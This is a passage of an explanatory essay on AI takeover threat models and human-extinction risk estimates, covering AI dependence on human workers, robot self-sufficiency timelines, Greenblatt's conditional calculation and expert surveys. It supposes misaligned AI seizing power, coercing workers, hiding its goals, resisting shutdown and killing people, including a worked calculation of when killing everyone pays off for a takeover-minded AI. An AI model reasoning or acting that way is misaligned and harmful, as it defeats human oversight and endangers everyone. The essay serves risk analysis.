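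A fast side effect would give people no such chance, but it would need an enormous industry. Waste heat from an industry growing 30% a year would take 24 years to warm the planet by about 7 °C, while an industry that doubled every month would do it in a little over nine months. People who still controlled the land, mines and power stations would be unlikely to let machines take all of these so quickly, so a side effect this fast could happen only after machines had taken over.

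A slow process can also remove people's ability to stop it as it goes along. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or gradually as people lose influence.

### Why an AI might need people alive

RAND's last requirement, that an AI keep running without people, also supports an argument that AI systems have a reason not to kill people. AI systems run on electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. The specialised chips they use last about five to seven years, and AI Impacts points out that much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is only in the heads of experienced engineers. Every advanced chip depends on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, and ASML itself has more than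 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*. A system that killed all these people would probably stop working soon afterwards.

The AI could try to learn all their jobs first. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be sure of its skills without practising them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could force or persuade the engineers to keep working, but it would then need to control a very large number of people in many countries. It might not care whether it survived, but then it probably has no long-term goals, and so less reason to seize power.

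A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. Some have partial solutions. Suppose an AI has a million chips that each run for six years, and chips don't wear out while switched off. It could run them all for six years, or run 100,000 at a time for 60 years. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because the grid would fail soon after its staff died, but an AI that had prepared could run some of its chips on solar panels. It would then have decades to learn to make more chips, if it had robots to do the work.

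Dependence also protects people only if the AI has time to wait. Suppose that an AI values its long-term survival at 100. If it kills everyone now, it has a 5% chance of learning to maintain itself before it breaks down, which is worth 5. If it waits ten years for better robots, it has a 10% chance of being shut down first. If it isn't shut down, it has a 95% chance of managing without people, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, far more than killing everyone now. But if it is certain that people will destroy it next week, waiting is worth 0, while killing everyone now is still worth 5. Like HAL in the novel, it would be most dangerous when it believed that it was about to be switched off for good.

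### How close machines are to replacing people

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term *self-sufficiency* for the point at which AI no longer needs people. Cotra counts a population of AI systems, along with the robots and factories that support them, as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to mine its own materials, make its own chips and build its own power stations.

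Industry is nowhere near this yet. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts a record 5 million industrial robots in operation, but these are mainly programmable arms, and most can't walk to a broken pump and mend it. Humanoid robots might one day do that, but the industry shipped only about 20,000 in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). At a centre in southern China, trainers teach humanoids by guiding their movements. A novice gets about one usable movement from 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer gets one from 50.

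Humanoids already do some simple factory work. At a Chinese maker of car parts, robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A robot that takes two and a half times as long can still do as much work in a day if it works 20 hours instead of eight.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Those robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but if a repair took 100 steps and each had a 98% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 90%. In Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu*, a manager at the robot company Keenon says that getting a robot to do 80% of a task is relatively easy and that 99.9% reliability is the real test. When Xiaomi tried two humanoids in its car factory, they did 90% of a job in three hours and needed people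 for the rest. Robots like these can be useful to a company whose staff correct their mistakes, but they would be much less useful to an AI if no people were left to do that.

BofA Global Research forecasts that 1.2 million humanoid robots will ship each year by 2030, 60 times the number shipped in 2025. If growth continued at the same rate after 2030 and none of the robots wore out, there would be about 57 million by the end of 2034. However, Reuters found that subsidies and government purchases support much of the industry, and most orders are still for one or two robots.

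In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published this year, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. Human hands are extremely sensitive, and a human body can heal and work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week.

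Recent evidence supports both of them. Executives and researchers told Reuters that China makes excellent robot hardware but the robots aren't intelligent enough for general work, which fits Cotra's view. The founder of the robot maker Unitree says robots often fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, which could be a problem with their brains, their hands or both. He thinks a breakthrough could take up to ten years.

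Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

### How long dependence would protect people

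Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over before they were fully self-sufficient, while people still did some of the physical work. People would then be alive but powerless. The AI systems could replace them later, so their dependence on people might only delay extinction.

Such an AI would not need skilled workers either. It could tell unskilled people what to do through earpieces and watch their work through cameras. Lee expects this to be possible in theory at least a decade before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is scattered across the world. Suppose AI now depends on 30 million people and machines take over 99% of their work. It would still need the equivalent of 300,000 full-time workers, and probably more people than that, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for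 1% of its work still needs someone there.

As the number of essential workers falls, so does people's power to stop an AI by refusing to work. A strike by millions would be very hard to break, but Cotra points out that a few thousand essential workers could be coerced or might even be willing to help. Companies have strong reasons to keep reducing the number, since demand for AI chips already exceeds what the factories can make. An AI that wanted to get rid of people might therefore only need to be useful while its owners automated the economy for their own benefit.

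Cotra also raises the possibility that AI could skip robots and design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find a way to do this but thinks it could take decades. If he is wrong about the timing, counting the humanoid robots in factories would give people little warning. Cotra would like researchers to map everything that people still do to keep AI running and to track how many people that takes each year. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today.

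## How likely extinction is if such a system took power

People who think an AI takeover would be a disaster disagree about whether anyone would survive it. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Both figures are conditional on a takeover and don't include the chance that one happens.

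He counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human being dies because of it within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the system changes their minds so drastically against their will that they become someone else, but not if they agree to become *uploads*, digital copies of their brains running on a computer. Anyone who thinks uploading kills the original person would need a higher estimate than his.

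### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt thinks a system with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. The deaths would probably be a side effect of *industrial expansion*, the very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers after a takeover. But keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, so they might survive if the system had even a *weak motive* to spare them, meaning it would give up only a tiny share of its resources to do so.

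He puts the chance that such a motive exists at 85%, and the chance that it is enough to save people from the expansion at 80%. The chance of both is

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%. He then makes two adjustments. He gives a 30% chance that the system cares about people much more than this, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them, which cuts the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. The system might also not want to expand quickly. With both adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

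He also considers two other causes. The first is that a system might end up with a specific wish about people that involves killing them, because people feature heavily in the material AI systems learn from. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. He thinks it unlikely because a system that thought its goals through would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive at the time.

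The other cause is the takeover itself. A system might kill people to win power or to make sure of keeping it, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from this at 5% if the expansion doesn't kill everyone. Humanity survives only if it escapes all three causes, so the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22.

Greenblatt gives 25%, and his inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of humanity killed is

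0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This is an average over very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to the death of everyone.

### Why a weak motive might fail

Greenblatt's 80% allows for several reasons why a system that cares slightly about people could still let them die. One is impatience. If a system considers a month's delay as bad as losing 1% of its resources, it won't wait a month to spare people when it would give up only a millionth of its resources for them. Greenblatt adds that impatient systems are less likely to take over, since they gain less from a plan that takes years and have more reason to accept a deal that benefits them immediately. They should therefore be rarer among systems that have taken over than among AI systems in general.

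A race between systems, like a war, could also override a weak motive to spare people, because any system that paused to build shelters would lose ground to its rivals. None would lose ground if they all paused for the same length of time, but they might be unable to agree on a pause or to trust one another to keep to it. People could then die even though every system would have preferred to spare them.

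A system might also never get round to sparing people, even if it slightly preferred to. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. The directors of a supermarket chain might all be happy to pay £5 to save a family of hedgehogs on a building site, but the bulldozers will probably go in anyway because it is nobody's job to look for hedgehogs. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI, since a system able to run a vast industrial expansion may be much better than a company at handling small tasks.

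One of Greenblatt's critics questioned whether a system that cares slightly about people would devote even a small share of its resources to them. Suppose that a system would have to give up one of the billion galaxies it could eventually reach in order to spare Earth. It would do so if it sets aside a billionth of its resources for people, however much that is, but not if it values humanity only as much as one extra star, because a galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind of caring, which he considers fairly natural. He argued that even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

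His 85% is therefore a bolder claim than it looks. Most AI systems might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but that preference alone would not make them give up a galaxy.

A system that cared enough to keep people alive might not preserve much else. Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth livable would probably take less than a billionth of the system's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Keeping them alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take an amount in between. A weak motive would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. A system willing to give up only a millionth of its resources to spare people would still release a disease if that raised its chance of winning from 90% to 95%.

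### Where a weak motive could come from

Most people give at least some weight to what others want, and a system trained on their writing might come to care a little about what people want too. It could also spare people because it expected to trade them to aliens.

Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's actions. People in another branch of the universe who kept control of their AI might use some of their resources for what the system here wants, if they predict that it will spare people in return. This works only if such people exist, want to make the bargain, and can predict the system well enough, and if the system cares about what happens in places it can never reach.

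In the discussion of his post, Greenblatt put the chance that kindness alone would lead the system to spare people at roughly 50%, and said trade was the more likely reason. If trade had a 70% chance of being enough, independent of kindness, the chance that at least one would be enough would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85%.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the reasoning but couldn't put the chance of an AI caring even slightly about people above 10–15%. The commenter assigned about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with people in other branches, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The commenter thinks developers would have to get a great deal right to make an AI care about people for their own sake, and that if they did, there would be no takeover.

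A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that half of all powerful systems would care slightly about people. If 40% of the systems that don't care take over, but only 4% of those that do, the share of takeovers by systems that care is

(0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 9%.

If slight care makes no difference to whether a system takes over, the share is 50%. The reader's argument works well for strong care, which might stop a system from seizing power. It is less convincing for a system that would devote only a billionth of its resources to people, because care that slight would hardly ever prevent a takeover but might still save people afterwards.

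But the reader also expects that if a misaligned system still cared about people, that care would nearly always be distorted. For example, the system might fill computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. Soares has much the same worry about improved copies. The two sides therefore disagree less about how often training would leave a system with some concern for people than about whether that concern would be for the people who actually exist.

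They also disagree about how many aliens would have to care whether humans survive. The reader thinks a sizeable share would have to care about losing humans in particular, rather than being just as happy with a trillion other contented beings. Greenblatt answers that sparing people takes so few resources that only a tiny fraction of aliens would need to offer something in exchange. This is the weakest part of both estimates, because nobody knows whether aliens exist, let alone what they would trade for.

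### What changes if slight care is unlikely

If we use 12.5%, the middle of the reader's range, and keep Greenblatt's 80%, the chance that a weak motive protects people falls from 68% to 10% (0.125 × 0.8).

The effect on the chance of extinction depends on what happens when the motive is missing or too weak. Greenblatt estimates that this is the case 32% of the time, but that expansion kills everyone only 15% of the time, just under half as often. The table keeps this proportion except where noted, and changes one or two of his figures at a time.

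| Change to Greenblatt's figures | Chance that a weak motive protects people | Chance of extinction from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 22% |
| The takeover itself has a 10% chance of killing everyone, not 5% | 68% | 27% |
| A weak motive is enough only half the time | 43% | 33% |
| Everyone dies whenever people are unprotected | 68% | 38% |
| Slight care is only 12.5% likely | 10% | 47% |
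| Slight care is only 12.5% likely, and everyone dies whenever people are unprotected | 10% | 91% |

Doubling the danger of the takeover itself adds only about five percentage points, while adopting the reader's view of slight care more than doubles the total. Someone who also thinks nobody would survive without protection ends up close to certainty, even with Greenblatt's figures for everything else. Greenblatt doesn't think such disagreements should affect what people do about AI, because a takeover would permanently disempower them whether it killed 25% or 90%. A parent who mainly wants to know whether her children would live might disagree.

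### Other estimates

Others have given numerical estimates of the risk, but their assumptions differ. Christiano gave his in the exchange with Soares, and Levin, another commenter on Greenblatt's post, gave a full set of probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much more pessimistic view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Conditional on takeover? |
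|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction | About 25% | Yes |
| Christiano | Billions of deaths | About 50% | Yes |
| Levin | Extinction, or a tiny number of survivors kept as if in a zoo | 29% | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Near certainty | No, but conditional on someone building superintelligence with methods like today's |

Christiano's figure is compatible with Greenblatt's, because a takeover could kill two billion people and leave six billion alive.

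Levin's 29% also looks close to Greenblatt's 25%, but the two are far apart. Levin's figure is an overall one, which includes futures with no takeover. He gives another 8% to AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. He also says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That fits a 37% chance of takeover in which half of humanity dies in the middle group of cases:

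(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

On that reading, the chance of extinction or something close to it, given a takeover, is about 78% (0.29 / 0.37), three times Greenblatt's figure. People often give a percentage without its condition, so it is easy to compare a conditional figure with an overall one by mistake.

Levin expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that defences tend to hold until they collapse, as when hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds. He also compares the danger to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

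The point about resistance makes sense for an AI that people could still hurt, but a much more powerful system might be able to ignore them. The comparison with airliners is weaker because everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, whereas people on Earth are so spread out that RAND's researchers had trouble finding any disaster that would reach them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so their forecast has to cover both the takeover and what follows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's estimate of "doom" at over 95%, but notes that people use the word for different outcomes. If he means extinction through a takeover, he must give each step more than 95%, because the product of two probabilities can't be higher than either one. With Greenblatt's figures, even someone certain of a takeover would put the chance of extinction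 at only 25%. The book's near certainty therefore requires being almost sure that no system would have a strong enough reason to spare people, which is hard to justify when nobody has seen what such a system would want.

Soares made a more modest claim this September in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, calling the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome". The most likely outcome could have a probability of 60%, or even 40% if there are several others.

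### From a conditional figure to an overall one

The overall chance of extinction through a takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of extinction if one happens. Carlsmith's original figures imply about a 5% chance that AI systems disempower nearly everyone by 2070, which is close to a takeover as Greenblatt defines it. Someone much more worried might put the chance of a takeover at 50%. The table multiplies each of these figures by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover, and by the 47% that results if slight care is unlikely.

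| Chance of takeover | Extinction if Greenblatt is right (25%) | Extinction if slight care is unlikely (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 23.5% |

Disagreement about how likely a takeover is changes the overall estimate tenfold, while disagreement about whether the AI would care slightly about humans roughly doubles it. The chance of a takeover is therefore probably the best place to start improving the estimate.

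The result leaves out extinction without a takeover, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a disease. Suppose such causes have a 1% chance of killing everyone if no takeover happens. With a 5% chance of takeover, the total chance of extinction rises from 1.25% to 1.25% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.2%. With a 50% chance of takeover, it rises only from 12.5% to 13%. People who think a takeover is unlikely have more reason to pay attention to these other causes.

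News reports often conflate AI takeover with human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a warning about takeover, which he could believe while still thinking that most people would survive, but the headline presents it as a warning about extinction.

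Adding up risk estimates can also easily count the same catastrophe twice. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts conducted in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median is 15%. Adding the two to get 25% would count the AI catastrophes twice, because the 15% already includes them. Adding separate figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could cause the same error, since an AI might start a pandemic or a nuclear war.

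### What experts say when asked

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys and has asked AI researchers about the future of the field since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

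AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it last month. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, if five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% but the mean is about 20%.

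The researchers disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He says that people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one here. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to rely on the median alone, but even a 1% chance of human extinction would be too high to ignore.

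These figures already include the chance of a takeover, so multiplying them by it would count it twice. They also combine extinction with disempowerment. If a researcher's 10% is entirely about takeovers, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the implied chance of extinction is 2.5%. With Levin's 78%, it is nearly 8%. A newspaper that reports a 10% chance of extinction is therefore claiming more than the researchers did.

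Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Across the versions of the question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The estimates depend even more on who answers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer to a similar question before the event was 50.5%.

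The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about deaths instead of disempowerment, in two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

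| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these experts might think extinction much less likely than a catastrophe on that scale. Any extinction that took less than five years would also count as such a catastrophe, so they can't consistently give it a higher chance. A slower extinction might not count. The experts' figures are conditional on the pace of progress, and Greenblatt's on a takeover, so they can't be compared directly either.

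Some researchers at AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

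Williams's 70% figure applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. If he thought that regulation or a slowdown had a 60% chance and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Irving's might cover a century, so it isn't clear which of them is more worried about the near future.

These figures are estimates rather than measurements, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Her objection is fair against anyone who presents a figure like 10% as a scientific finding. But people who have to decide what to do about AI need some estimate of the danger, and a calculation like Greenblatt's at least lets them replace the inputs they disagree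 with.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than that text.
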